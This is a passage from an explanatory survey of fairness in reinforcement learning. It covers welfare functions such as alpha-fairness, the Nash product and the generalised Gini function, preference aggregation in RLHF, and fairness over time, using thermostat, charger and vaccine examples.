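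Health economists know this problem well. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, explained that relative measures of inequality can rank populations differently depending on whether researchers count health or ill health. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, derived measures that work for both health and ill health, including one related to the coefficient of variation. Bosmans (2016), in *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, accepted that the two rankings should agree, but thought that requiring the same measure for both was too demanding.

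For FinA, reducing everyone's harm can therefore make a system look less fair. If three people are 5, 6 and 7 degrees from what they want, the coefficient of variation is 0.14. If another system brings each of them 4 degrees closer, the distances are 1, 2 and 3 degrees and the coefficient rises to 0.41. The standard deviation would stay the same, and the average distance would fall from 6 degrees to 2.

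## Can one formula balance equity against total benefit?

The coefficient of variation can improve while everyone becomes worse off, and total benefit can rise while one person gets nothing. Some welfare functions increase with both total benefit and evenness, but they differ in how much lost benefit a gain in evenness can offset.

### Three conditions for a fair function

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require a fair welfare function to meet three conditions. Efficiency means that the score rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Impartiality means that the score stays the same if two people swap returns, so (30, 30, 0) and (0, 30, 30) are equally good. Equity means that the function obeys a strict form of the Pigou-Dalton principle, in which a transfer to a worse-off person must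 raise the score, not just leave it unchanged.

Suppose three people have 5, 10 and 20 comfortable hours a month. The table shows how five measures respond when those hours change. The Gini column uses weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for the worst-off, middle and best-off person.

| Hours | Sum | Lowest | Product | Gini | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20 | 35 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.6 | 0.53 |
| 5, 13, 17 (3 hours moved) | 35 | 5 | 1,105 | 9.0 | 0.43 |
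| 5, 10, 25 (5 hours added) | 40 | 5 | 1,250 | 9.3 | 0.64 |
| 5, 5, 5 (levelled down) | 15 | 5 | 125 | 5.0 | 0 |

The second row shows a Pigou-Dalton transfer. It raises the product and the Gini score but leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum fails the equity condition. The lowest value does not change either, because the transfer was between the two better-off people.

In the third row, the best-off person gains 5 hours and nobody loses any. The sum, the product and the Gini score all rise, as efficiency requires, but the coefficient of variation gets worse. It reaches its ideal value of zero in the last row, where two people lose hours and nobody gains any. Zimmer and colleagues include efficiency to rule out such results.

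### From the sum to maximin

Maximin scores a policy by the lowest return. It gives all four rows above the same score, since the worst-off person has 5 hours in each. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest returns, then the third-lowest, and so on, which puts the levelled-down row last.

The Nash product multiplies everyone's returns together. If one person's return is zero, the product is zero, so maximising it gives everyone more than zero whenever that is possible. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which network engineers call proportional fairness.

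Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of functions called alpha-fairness, which includes the product and runs from the sum to maximin:

score = Σ xᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log xᵢ when α = 1

Here xᵢ is one person's return. When α (alpha) is 0, the formula is the sum of the returns. When α is 1, it is equivalent to the Nash product, and as α grows it approaches maximin. The designer chooses α, and a higher value puts more emphasis on people with low returns.

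The shared thermostat is an example of this effect. The sleeper and the worker are both comfortable at 64.5 degrees and the relaxer is comfortable at 77, so the only choice is how to divide 30 hours between the two settings.

| Function | Hours at 64.5 | Sleeper, worker, relaxer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 30 | 30, 30, 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 24 | 24, 24, 6 |
| Nash product (α = 1) | 20 | 20, 20, 10 |
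| α = 2 | 17.6 | 17.6, 17.6, 12.4 |
| Maximin | 15 | 15, 15, 15 |

The Nash product gives the same hours as equal turns would if people used them considerately, because each person in effect controls a third of the time. Ju and colleagues describe a similar result for two jobs that compete for one machine. The product gives each job half the machine's time, however much more one of them earns. If one job earns 3 per turn and the other 1, their average returns are 1.5 and 0.5. Maximin gives the higher-earning job a quarter of the turns, so both average 0.75 and the total falls from 2 to 1.5.

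### The generalised Gini function

The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

G = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest return. Each person's weight depends on their rank, so the relaxer has the largest weight only while they are worst off. A fixed extra weight would stay with the relaxer even after their return became the highest.

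With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the best division of the 30 hours is 15 at each setting. However, the Gini function can also switch abruptly as the weights change. In this example, it divides the hours equally if the weight on the worst-off person is above one half, but holds 64.5 for all 30 hours if that weight is below one half. Alpha-fairness moves gradually between those results.

Siddique and colleagues halved the weight at each step up the ranking in their 2020 experiments, so the weights for three people are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The worst-off person's weight is greater than everyone else's combined, so an extra hour for that person outweighs the loss of an hour by each of the others, no matter how many others there are.

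### Scoring the classroom

The table uses five welfare functions to score the satisfaction rates that Zhao and colleagues published for the simulated classroom. The first set of Gini weights is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the second is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Function | FAIRO | Median rule | Round robin | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.924 | 2.136 | 1.848 | 2.157 |
| Nash product | 0.264 | 0.346 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
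| Maximin | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.583 | 0.638 |
| Gini, first weights | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.599 | 0.683 |
| Gini, second weights | 0.639 | 0.598 | 0.589 | 0.657 |

The median rule scores higher than FAIRO on the sum, the product and the first Gini function, while FAIRO scores higher on maximin and the second Gini function. Both Gini functions meet all three conditions, so the conditions cannot decide between FAIRO and the median rule. The two functions give different results because they weight the gain and the losses differently. FAIRO's lowest rate is 0.084 higher than the median rule's, but its middle rate is 0.122 lower and its highest is 0.174 lower. With the first function's weights, the gain counts for 0.048 and the losses for a total of 0.060. With the second function's weights, the gain counts for 0.067 and the losses for 0.027.

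Alpha-fairness reverses the result only at a very high setting. The median rule still scores slightly better than FAIRO at α = 7, and FAIRO scores better at α = 8. A designer who considers FAIRO fairer is therefore giving the worst-off learner much more priority than the Nash product does.

The disagreement disappears when the single network is added. It satisfied two learners more often than FAIRO did and the third equally often, so every function that rises with each person's return must rank it above FAIRO. Maximin ties them because it does not rise when only better-off people gain. The coefficient of variation favours FAIRO (0.006, against 0.099 for the single network). In the simulated house, where FAIRO levelled down, every function in the table would also rank round robin first, and only a measure of spread would favour FAIRO.

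### An early reward for fairness

Scoring a finished policy is easy, but training a program to find a good one is harder. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the best total from now on into the next reward and the best total after that. This split works for a sum but not for a product or a Gini score, because the value of giving the relaxer another hour then depends on how many hours everyone will have in the end.

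Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked around this by giving each agent (a program acting for one user) a reward that already includes fairness:

reward = (ū ÷ c) ÷ (ε + |uᵢ ÷ ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is the agent's average benefit so far, ū is the average across all agents, c is the largest benefit possible in one step, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator rewards the group for doing well, and the denominator penalises an agent for being far above or below the average.

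Penalising agents above the average can reward levelling down. Suppose two agents average 0.9 and 0.5, with c at 1 and ε at 0.1, so that each gets a reward of about 1.8. If the first agent's average drops to 0.5 and the second's stays the same, each gets a reward of 5. Jiang and Lu proved that the best policies under their reward waste nothing, but the proof assumes that other agents can use whatever one agent gives up. That assumption fits computer memory or network capacity better than a thermostat, where making one person less comfortable may help nobody. Zimmer and colleagues object that the method assumes all agents have equal access to the resource.

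Jiang and Lu tested their method with four agents on a grid of 25 squares, one of which held a resource that only one agent could use at a time. Each agent had one sub-policy for pursuing its own benefit and others for behaving differently, and a controller learned when to switch between them. When agents pursued only their own benefit, the luckiest occupied the resource 88 percent of the time and the unluckiest never did. The new method had the lowest coefficient of variation and the highest minimum of any method tested, but used the resource slightly less overall. Training all the agents to maximise the lowest return worked less well, because each agent had little control over a number that depended on everyone.

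### Training on the welfare function directly

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard learning algorithms to the Gini function. One of them, a deep Q-network, estimates the future return of each action separately for every user and chooses the action whose estimates have the highest Gini score.

The other two use policy gradients. A policy gradient shows how a small change in the policy would change the return, so the program can repeatedly adjust the policy to increase the return. With several people, the program calculates a gradient for each person, weights it and adds the results. For the Gini function, each person's weight depends on their current rank. For alpha-fairness, it is their return raised to the power −α.

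For example, if the sleeper, the worker and the relaxer have returns of 25, 25 and 5 and the program maximises the Nash product, their weights are 1/25, 1/25 and 1/5. An extra hour at 77 degrees then adds 0.2 to the score and an extra hour at 64.5 adds 0.08, so the program moves towards 77. When the returns are 20, 20 and 10, an extra hour at either setting adds 0.1, and the program stops adjusting.

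The first experiment by Siddique and colleagues treated two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, as the users. The program could introduce otters, control their numbers, prevent abalone poaching, split its effort between the last two or do nothing. Over ten simulated years, the standard algorithms produced a higher total density of animals, but it was divided much less equally between the two species. Every Gini version had a lower coefficient of variation and a higher minimum density.

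They also tested the algorithms on traffic lights serving four roads and on a data centre dividing bandwidth among 16 computers. At the traffic lights, the Gini versions shared waiting time more evenly than the standard algorithms, but average waits were somewhat longer. Both did better than lights that changed on a fixed cycle. This is good evidence that the algorithms optimise what the designer asks for, though the researchers judged success using Gini weights they had chosen themselves.

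Zimmer and colleagues extended the approach to systems with several controllers, each responsible for some of the users. Each controller has one network that learns to benefit that controller's users and passes its suggestions to a second network, which learns to raise everyone's welfare. The method accepts any welfare function with a gradient, so a designer can replace the Gini function with alpha-fairness without redesigning the program.

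Neither of those papers includes a guarantee of how quickly the program learns, but Ju and colleagues provided one in 2023 for problems with a limited number of states and actions. Their method works out how often each action should occur in each state, instead of using the Bellman equation. Multiplying each frequency by a person's reward for that action in that state, then adding the results, gives that person's expected return, so standard optimisation software can find the fairest policy efficiently. The thermostat table is a simple version of this calculation, with the number of hours at 64.5 as the only unknown.

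When the rewards are unknown in advance, the program uses the most favourable values consistent with the data so far, which leads it to try unfamiliar actions. Its total shortfall from the best policy then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 times as many rounds, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round is a tenth as large. But the limit grows with the square of the number of people, and the proof requires everyone's reward to stay above zero.

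### Newer methods

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to make the function easier to change. In a 2026 paper on Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique, Li and Cao train one network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so users can choose the weights after training instead of asking for a new program.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, go further by leaving the original program unchanged. They train a second network to estimate how each action would affect welfare, given what each person has received so far, and multiply the original program's action probabilities by scores based on those estimates. Suppose a thermostat has a 90 percent chance of choosing 64.5 degrees and a 10 percent chance of choosing 77. If the score for 77 is nine times the score for 64.5, the two settings become equally likely.

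In experiments, this method raised welfare while preserving most of the original performance. But it depends on the original program giving the fairer action some chance. If a thermostat has learned never to choose 77, the probability of that setting is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any score.

A designer may not need a special algorithm if the people are alike. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, proved this for systems such as a taxi platform with identical drivers. If the platform shuffles the drivers' names at random before applying its policy, every driver has the same expected return, which is the average. The policy with the highest average is therefore also the best under any of the fairness functions they consider. Tu and colleagues applied the result to taxi pricing and dispatching with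 New York City trip records, and their approach balanced fairness and efficiency better than the methods they compared it with.

The result covers expected earnings, so an individual driver can still have a bad month. It also does not apply to the shared thermostat, because one occupant still wants 77 degrees however the names are shuffled.

Some systems can promote fairness without making every decision themselves. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a mediator that only chooses which agent acts first, as leader. In their simplest example, two people want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. The leader decides where they go and gets 2, while the other gets 1. After ten evenings with the same leader, the returns are 20 and 10, whereas alternating gives 15 each. Alternation is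 not always the best rule, so the mediator learns whom to choose by maximising the lowest return. It can also reward agents that behaved fairly with another turn as leader. They note that a designer could maximise the Nash product or a Gini function instead.

### One language model for people who disagree

Training one language model to serve everyone is also a shared decision. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. A penalty limits how far it moves from the original model.

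A single reward model has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, even if the developers never decide how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that training on pooled judgements from an unrepresentative group follows an implicit rule for combining preferences and does not reflect society's preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites Siththaranjan and colleagues, who identified this rule as the Borda count, a voting method that gives an answer one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it.

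The Borda count can reward dishonesty. Suppose two people rank three answers X, Y, Z and a third person ranks them Y, Z, X. X and Y tie with 4 points each. If one of the first two pretends to prefer Z to Y, Y drops to 3 points and X wins. A company that pays people to judge answers may never notice, because the false ranking looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

Pooling may not even produce the greatest total benefit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the effect of giving one source of training data slightly more weight. Under standard RLHF, the effects on total welfare average to zero across the sources, but giving some sources more weight could still increase it, which would be impossible if the weights were already optimal.

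In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed an explicit alternative called MaxMin-RLHF. It learns a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Because it applies maximin to groups, it can neglect a dissatisfied person within a satisfied group.

The method also needs a good estimate of what each group wants, which is hard to get for a small group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) explain in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. An estimate for a group that provides 1 percent of the judgements therefore has about ten times the error of one based on all of them. In one of their tests, the minority had to provide about 20 percent of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

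Their solution is to use everyone's judgements to learn which features matter to people, and each group's own judgements only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. They tested this on film reviews and school mathematics. For the reviews, the simulated majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted positive and fairly short ones. For mathematics, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average score.

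| Task and minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics, 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true preferences gave the minority 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics, so both methods fell well short of what was possible. Sharing information helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority's share reached 15 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues used small language models, with formulas instead of human judges. Their headline results cover only the minority, so readers can't tell from them how much the majority lost.

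Another drawback of maximin is that the program must work out which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues derived a guarantee under which halving a measure of the difference between the groups can multiply the data needed for this by 16. Helping the wrong group first matters less, though, when the two are almost equally badly off.

Both methods fix the balance between groups during training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that this limits later choices, because a model trained with one set of weights concentrates on answers that score well under those weights. A system that kept a wider range of answers could choose among them once the weights were known. *MPO* (2025) offers a partial version of this, a method for mixing diverse preferences after training.

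### Is choosing the function the real dispute?

Someone who disagrees with the result of a welfare function can object to the function itself. The third learner in the classroom could demand maximin while the other two demand the sum, and they would then be arguing about the formula's exponent instead of the lessons. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even in a very small problem.

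In one game, two players can agree on an option that pays them 4 and 1, or on another that pays them 2 each. The first has the higher sum and the second has the higher minimum. Tossing a fair coin between them gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which has the highest Nash product (the two payoffs multiplied together). The sum, the minimum and the Nash product all have serious defenders. If the players train separate programs to maximize different functions, the programs may choose different options, and then both players get nothing.

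A designer who declines to choose a welfare function and simply maximises total reward has still chosen one, the sum, even if the relaxer does badly under it. Zimmer and colleagues see an advantage in welfare functions because they make the system's objective explicit. This at least gives the relaxer something specific to challenge.

The conditions also rule out some positions. Stastny and colleagues compare payoffs of (15, 10) with (1, 11). The second player does better under the second option, but no impartial function that respects efficiency ranks it higher, because both the lower and the higher payoff are larger in the first option. The remaining disagreement is about how much some people should lose so that a worse-off person can gain.

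Programs can also adapt to disagreement. Stastny and colleagues designed some that could follow more than one welfare function and look for one the other player's program would accept. These programs cooperated significantly more often. However, a program that gives way easily is easy to exploit, and one that never gives way may fail to reach an agreement.

A more practical answer is to offer people a short list of policies instead of a formula. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a family of averages that ranks policies the same way as alpha-fairness. Their algorithm starts by finding the best policy near maximin, then works out how far towards the sum that policy remains good enough. It then adds a new policy and repeats until the list covers the whole range.

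They tested this on simulated disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, a taxi serving four routes, and an Indian health programme that could telephone only some of its enrolled mothers. Whichever function in the family they used, a list of three policies always included one that achieved at least 94 percent of the best score for disaster relief, 97 percent for the taxi and 98 percent for the health programme. Three policies picked at random achieved only 54 to 59 percent. The best score is the highest among a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained.

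A rule can score close to the best and still differ from it in a way that matters to someone. If the only options in the classroom were FAIRO and the median rule, the median rule would always achieve at least 87 percent of the best score on this family of functions. But the third learner would be satisfied in about 8 fewer steps per hundred than under FAIRO, and might not consider that close enough.

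The list also doesn't determine who should choose from it. The three health policies helped mothers of different ages and education levels by different amounts, so the staff would still have to decide which mothers to call. The staff could compare the effects on each group without understanding the formula, and the mothers could too if the programme published those effects.

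## Over what stretch of time should fairness hold?

A designer who has chosen a welfare function still has to decide when to calculate it. Two people can finish a year with equal returns even though one received nothing for the first six months. A system can also give two people equal returns on average, across all the ways a year might go, and still leave one with nothing in the year that actually happens.

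### When to check

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, give the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan ships 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. Another ships 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, and the first requires fewer shipments. But after two months of the first plan, A has received 40,000 doses and B has received none, and people in B may fall ill while they wait.

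Fairness is non-Markovian when the current state is not enough to judge it. Two different histories can lead to the same state and still require different decisions.

Alamdari and colleagues define four kinds of fairness over time. All four use a measure of how well each person is doing, such as the number of doses received so far, but they apply it at different times. Long-term fairness applies it only at the end of the process, periodic fairness at regular intervals, such as every month, and anytime fairness at every step. Bounded fairness applies it at the moments that meet some condition, such as the delivery of another million doses. The designer also chooses how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or taking the worst.

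Suppose two neighbours, Alice and Bob, share a charger that can serve one electric car a night, and both want it every night. Over eight nights it serves them in the order AAABABBB. If we measure unfairness by the difference between their total turns so far, it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after each successive night.

The long-term gap is 0. Checking every four nights gives gaps of 2 and 0, an average of 1, while checking every night gives an average of 1.75. For bounded fairness, suppose a check happens whenever both neighbours have had a turn since the last check. This happens after the fourth and sixth nights. The gap is 2 both times, so the average is 2 and leaves out the equal finish.

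| Order of turns | Long-term | Periodic (every 4 nights) | Anytime | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAABABBB | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| AAAABBBB | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ABABABAB | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AAAAAAAA | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | no checks |

Long-term fairness is the same for the first three orders, although Bob waits four nights for his first turn in one of them and only one night in another. Periodic fairness depends on how often we check. If we check AAABABBB every three nights instead of every four, the average gap rises from 1 to 2.5.

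The last row shows a danger of bounded fairness. If the charger always serves Alice, the condition that triggers a fairness check is never met, so a program that loses points for gaps could avoid every penalty by never serving Bob. The condition should be something the program cannot prevent, such as the passing of eight nights.

An average gap also doesn't show who is ahead. Under ABABABAB, Bob is never ahead of Alice. The order ABBAABBA has the same average gap of 0.5, but the two neighbours take turns being ahead. Alamdari and colleagues suggest adding up how far each person is above or below the average at every step, so that being ahead at one time can make up for being behind at another. By this measure, Alice finishes 2 above and Bob 2 below under ABABABAB, and both finish at zero under ABBAABBA.

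How often to check for fairness depends on how waiting affects people. A late dose cannot undo an illness, which is a good reason to check a vaccine programme frequently. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account. Neighbours who share one car charger and drive very little may care only about the monthly totals. Exact equality every night is impossible for them, because with one charger somebody is always ahead after the first night.

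### Giving the program a memory

Alamdari and colleagues, like Siddique, Li and Cao, add a record of the past to the state, such as a count of each person's turns. The program can then learn one action for when Alice has had three nights and Bob one, and another for the reverse.

Some rules need very little memory. To alternate, the program only has to store who had the charger last. But this isn't enough to correct an earlier imbalance. After AAAB, alternation gives the next turn to A, although Bob is still two turns behind.

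Alamdari and colleagues proved that a limited memory is enough exactly when a machine with a fixed number of internal states could calculate how everyone is doing by reading the history one step at a time. A count of turns that can rise forever fails this test, because there is always a larger number to store. They point out that real systems may not run long enough for this limit to matter.

Memory also slows learning, since the program has to learn what to do in the same situation for many different histories. Their algorithm, FairQCM (fair Q-learning with counterfactual memories), learns more from each experience. Suppose Alice has had three nights and Bob one, and the program serves Bob. It records the new counts, three and two, and how fair they are. It then works out what serving Bob would have led to if Alice had started with one night and Bob with three, and learns from that imaginary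 case too. The program can therefore learn from one real night that serving Bob is right after one history and wrong after another.

This works because the cars and the charger behave the same way whatever the counts are. The program must also choose the imaginary histories before it sees the result of its action. Otherwise, it could invent extra cases only after lucky results and overestimate how common such results are. Under standard conditions, the simplest version of FairQCM eventually finds the best policy.

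In one experiment, a simulated shop baked a doughnut at each of 100 steps and had to give it to one of five customers. Each customer was at the counter 80 percent of the time, and a doughnut given to an absent customer was wasted. At every step, the program scored the Nash product of everyone's doughnuts, a form of anytime fairness. FairQCM did better than the other learning methods, including one with the same memory but no imaginary cases. A network that learned what to remember did better than some of the hand-designed memories and stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

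The other main experiment simulated a bank with four customers in two groups. The bank granted one loan at each of 40 steps, and its fairness score was the difference between the groups' numbers of loans. FairQCM again did best, and every method reached the required profit of 10 percent. But groups that receive equal numbers of loans may not benefit equally. Customers in one group began with a 50 percent chance of repaying, and anyone who defaulted became less creditworthy, so some of the loans that improved the score will have harmed the people who got them.

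These tests were small and took less than a day on one computer. Nagy, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues (2025) have since published a reproduction study, *Remembering to Be Fair Again*.

### What perfect memory costs

Counts stay small over eight nights, but a thermostat that can change every six minutes makes 87,600 decisions a year. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, call a memory of everyone's full total "perfect recall". Suppose each step gives a person a benefit between 0 and 1, and the program rounds totals to whole numbers. It must then allow for about 100 possible totals per person after 100 steps and 10,000 after 10,000 steps. For ten people, the number of combinations rises from about 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰.

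Storing averages instead of totals doesn't solve the problem, because the program then has to store the number of steps, which also grows forever. Later decisions also change the average less. After 10,000 steps, one decision can move it by only one ten-thousandth, which gives the program very little to learn from.

Kumar and Yeoh propose letting the past fade:

new memory = γₚ × old memory + latest benefit

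The factor γₚ, which is between 0 and 1, works like the γ in the definition of return, except that it reduces the weight of past benefits instead of future ones. When γₚ is 0.9, last night's turn counts for 0.9, the one before for 0.81, and so on. The memory of someone who benefits fully at every step approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − γₚ), or 10. Ten people therefore produce about 10¹⁰ combinations of memory values, however long the system runs.

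Slower discounting increases the number of combinations to track. With γₚ at 0.99, the limit is 100, which gives 10²⁰ combinations for ten people, as many as perfect recall requires after 100 steps. Discounting therefore stops the number from growing indefinitely, but it can still be large.

To choose γₚ, Kumar and Yeoh suggest thinking about its half-life, the number of steps after which a benefit counts half as much. The half-life is about 6.6 steps when γₚ is 0.9 and 69 steps when it is 0.99. How long that is in real time depends on the length of a step. With γₚ at 0.99, the weight of a turn would take almost ten weeks to halve for a charger used once a night, but about seven hours for a thermostat with six-minute steps. To get a half-life of one week, the thermostat would need a γₚ of about 0.9996.

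They tested the idea on ten simulated people who competed for two items at each step. Eight of them got a benefit between 0 and 1 from an item, and the other two always got between 0.8 and 1, so a program that maximized only total benefit would keep choosing those two. The reward gave fairness a weight of 90 percent and total benefit 10 percent, and each run lasted between 100 and 10,000 steps.

A program with no memory produced very unequal results. Perfect recall worked well for runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Programs with discounted memories learned fair policies at every length. The best discount factor, γₚ, depended on the welfare function. A value of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but maximin needed 0.99 because its score changes only when the worst-off person's position does, so the program gets feedback less often.

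Kumar and Yeoh judged all the programs by people's full, undiscounted totals, so the discounted programs looked fair even with old losses counted in full. But the experiment doesn't rule out perfect recall, because each program trained for only a million steps, which is 100 complete runs when each run has 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up when training ended, and that perfect recall might succeed with much more training.

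The numbers can also stay small without any forgetting. If Alice and Bob alternate, their totals rise forever but never differ by more than one, so the program could store only the difference. Alamdari and colleagues used a memory like this for the bank. It is enough for maximin, which requires only how far each person is above the lowest total, but not for the Nash product, which depends on the totals themselves. However, the difference can become large when the program treats somebody badly while it is still learning. Kumar and Yeoh did not test storing only the difference.

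### The moral cost of forgetting

Kumar and Yeoh also think discounting can be fairer. They cite psychological research showing that people care less about distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily. In their example, Alice uses a resource alone for ten steps before Bob joins. A program with perfect recall then favours Bob until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him.

Suppose the charger goes each night to whoever has the lower remembered total. If past nights kept their full weight, Bob would get ten nights in a row. With γₚ at 0.9, Alice's ten nights count for only 6.5 by the time Bob arrives. He gets five nights in a row, and then the two alternate.

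Now suppose Bob was there from the beginning and wanted the charger every night, but the program ignored him. The totals are still ten and zero, so he again gets five nights in a row and stays about five behind for good. Discounting treats both cases the same, so the newcomer gets five extra nights he may have no claim to, while the neglected neighbour gets back only half of what he lost. A better solution is to count only the nights when both neighbours wanted the charger. The newcomer would then start level with Alice, and the neglected neighbour would get all ten nights back.

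Discounting also makes debts disappear with time. If both neighbours went away for 30 nights after Bob's ten bad ones, Alice's remembered total would fall from 6.5 to 0.3. Bob would get one night, and the program would then treat Alice as the one who was behind. The research on forgiveness doesn't justify this, because it describes how people tend to feel about old wrongs, and Bob may not have forgiven this one.

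A better reason to give losses less weight over time is that compensation can come too late to help. The half-life of that weight should therefore reflect how long a loss matters, which is much longer for a missed vaccine than for a chilly evening. By that standard, many systems discount losses quickly. FinA, for example, ignores any harm more than 100 steps old, which was ten hours in its simulated house.

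A designer can also have the program learn with a discounted memory while somebody else keeps and checks the full totals, as Kumar and Yeoh did when they scored their experiments. If the totals show that Bob is still five nights behind, the neighbours can decide for themselves whether to let it go.

### Fair chances and fair results

Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin once, and the winner gets the charger for the next ten nights. Before the toss, each can expect five nights on average, the same as if they alternated, but one of them will get all ten nights and the other none.

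There are two ways to apply a welfare function W when returns depend on chance. The welfare of expected returns, W(E[G]), averages each person's return over all possible outcomes, then scores those averages. Expected welfare, E[W(G)], scores each outcome, then averages the scores. The table compares them using the square root of the Nash product, which gives a score of 5 when both neighbours get five nights.

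| Rule for ten nights | Nights for Alice and Bob | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Alice | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss | 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 5 | 0 |
| A toss every night | varies | 5 | 4.7 |
| Alternation | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

The welfare of expected returns gives a single toss the same score as alternation. Expected welfare gives the single toss the lowest possible score, because somebody gets nothing however the coin lands. Tossing every night does almost as well as alternating, since luck tends to even out, but there is still an 11 percent chance that one neighbour gets two nights or fewer.

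Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, prefer expected welfare because they want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs and fair only on average over many runs. Alice and Bob will have only one set of ten nights, so a policy that is fair on average over many sets would still be unfair to whoever loses the toss.

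But expected welfare gives a single toss the same score as always serving Alice, although Bob would surely rather have the toss. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in a 1967 comment on John Harsanyi's argument that a society should rank risky options as a rational individual does, by their expected value. Diamond imagined a choice between giving a benefit to one person for certain and holding a lottery between two people. An impartial society that looks only at final results must be indifferent, because either way one person gets the benefit and the other doesn't. Diamond thought the lottery was better because it gives the second person "a fair shake". He thought a society should care about how it chooses as well as what happens.

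His argument is most convincing when people cannot share or take turns, as with a single dose of medicine. The charger is available every night, so the neighbours can have fair results as well as fair chances. They could toss a coin to decide who goes first and then alternate. If they shared it for only nine nights, the toss would also give them an equal chance of getting the extra turn.

Choosing rules by expected welfare can also be wasteful. Suppose another rule gives each neighbour one night and leaves the charger unused for the other eight. Its Nash product is 1, compared with 0 for a single toss, although both neighbours might prefer an even chance of ten nights to one guaranteed night. The Nash product is an extreme case because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Under a Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the toss scores 3.3 and ranks above one night each. Four nights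 each would score 4 and still rank above the toss, even though it wastes two nights.

Fair chances have a practical drawback too. Suppose the coin lands in Alice's favour, and the program recalculates the next morning using only the returns it expects from then on. By that calculation, leaving the charger with Alice has a welfare of zero, and a new toss looks much better. The program would toss again every night unless it kept a record that Bob had already had his chance.

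### Why fair results need memory

Fan and colleagues show how much expected welfare depends on memory with an example that also works for the charger. On the first night, one neighbour is picked at random to use it. On the second night, the program chooses. If it has a record of who went first, it can pick the other neighbour, so that both have one turn and the score is 1. Without that record, it picks the right neighbour only half the time. Otherwise one neighbour gets both turns and the score is 0, so the expected welfare is 0.5. In the general version, one of n people is served at random, and the program then serves n − 1 people. Without memory, the expected welfare is at most 1/n, or 0.1 for ten people.

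The welfare of expected returns doesn't reveal this problem. A program with no memory that picks at random on the second night still gets a perfect score of 1, because it gives each neighbour one turn on average.

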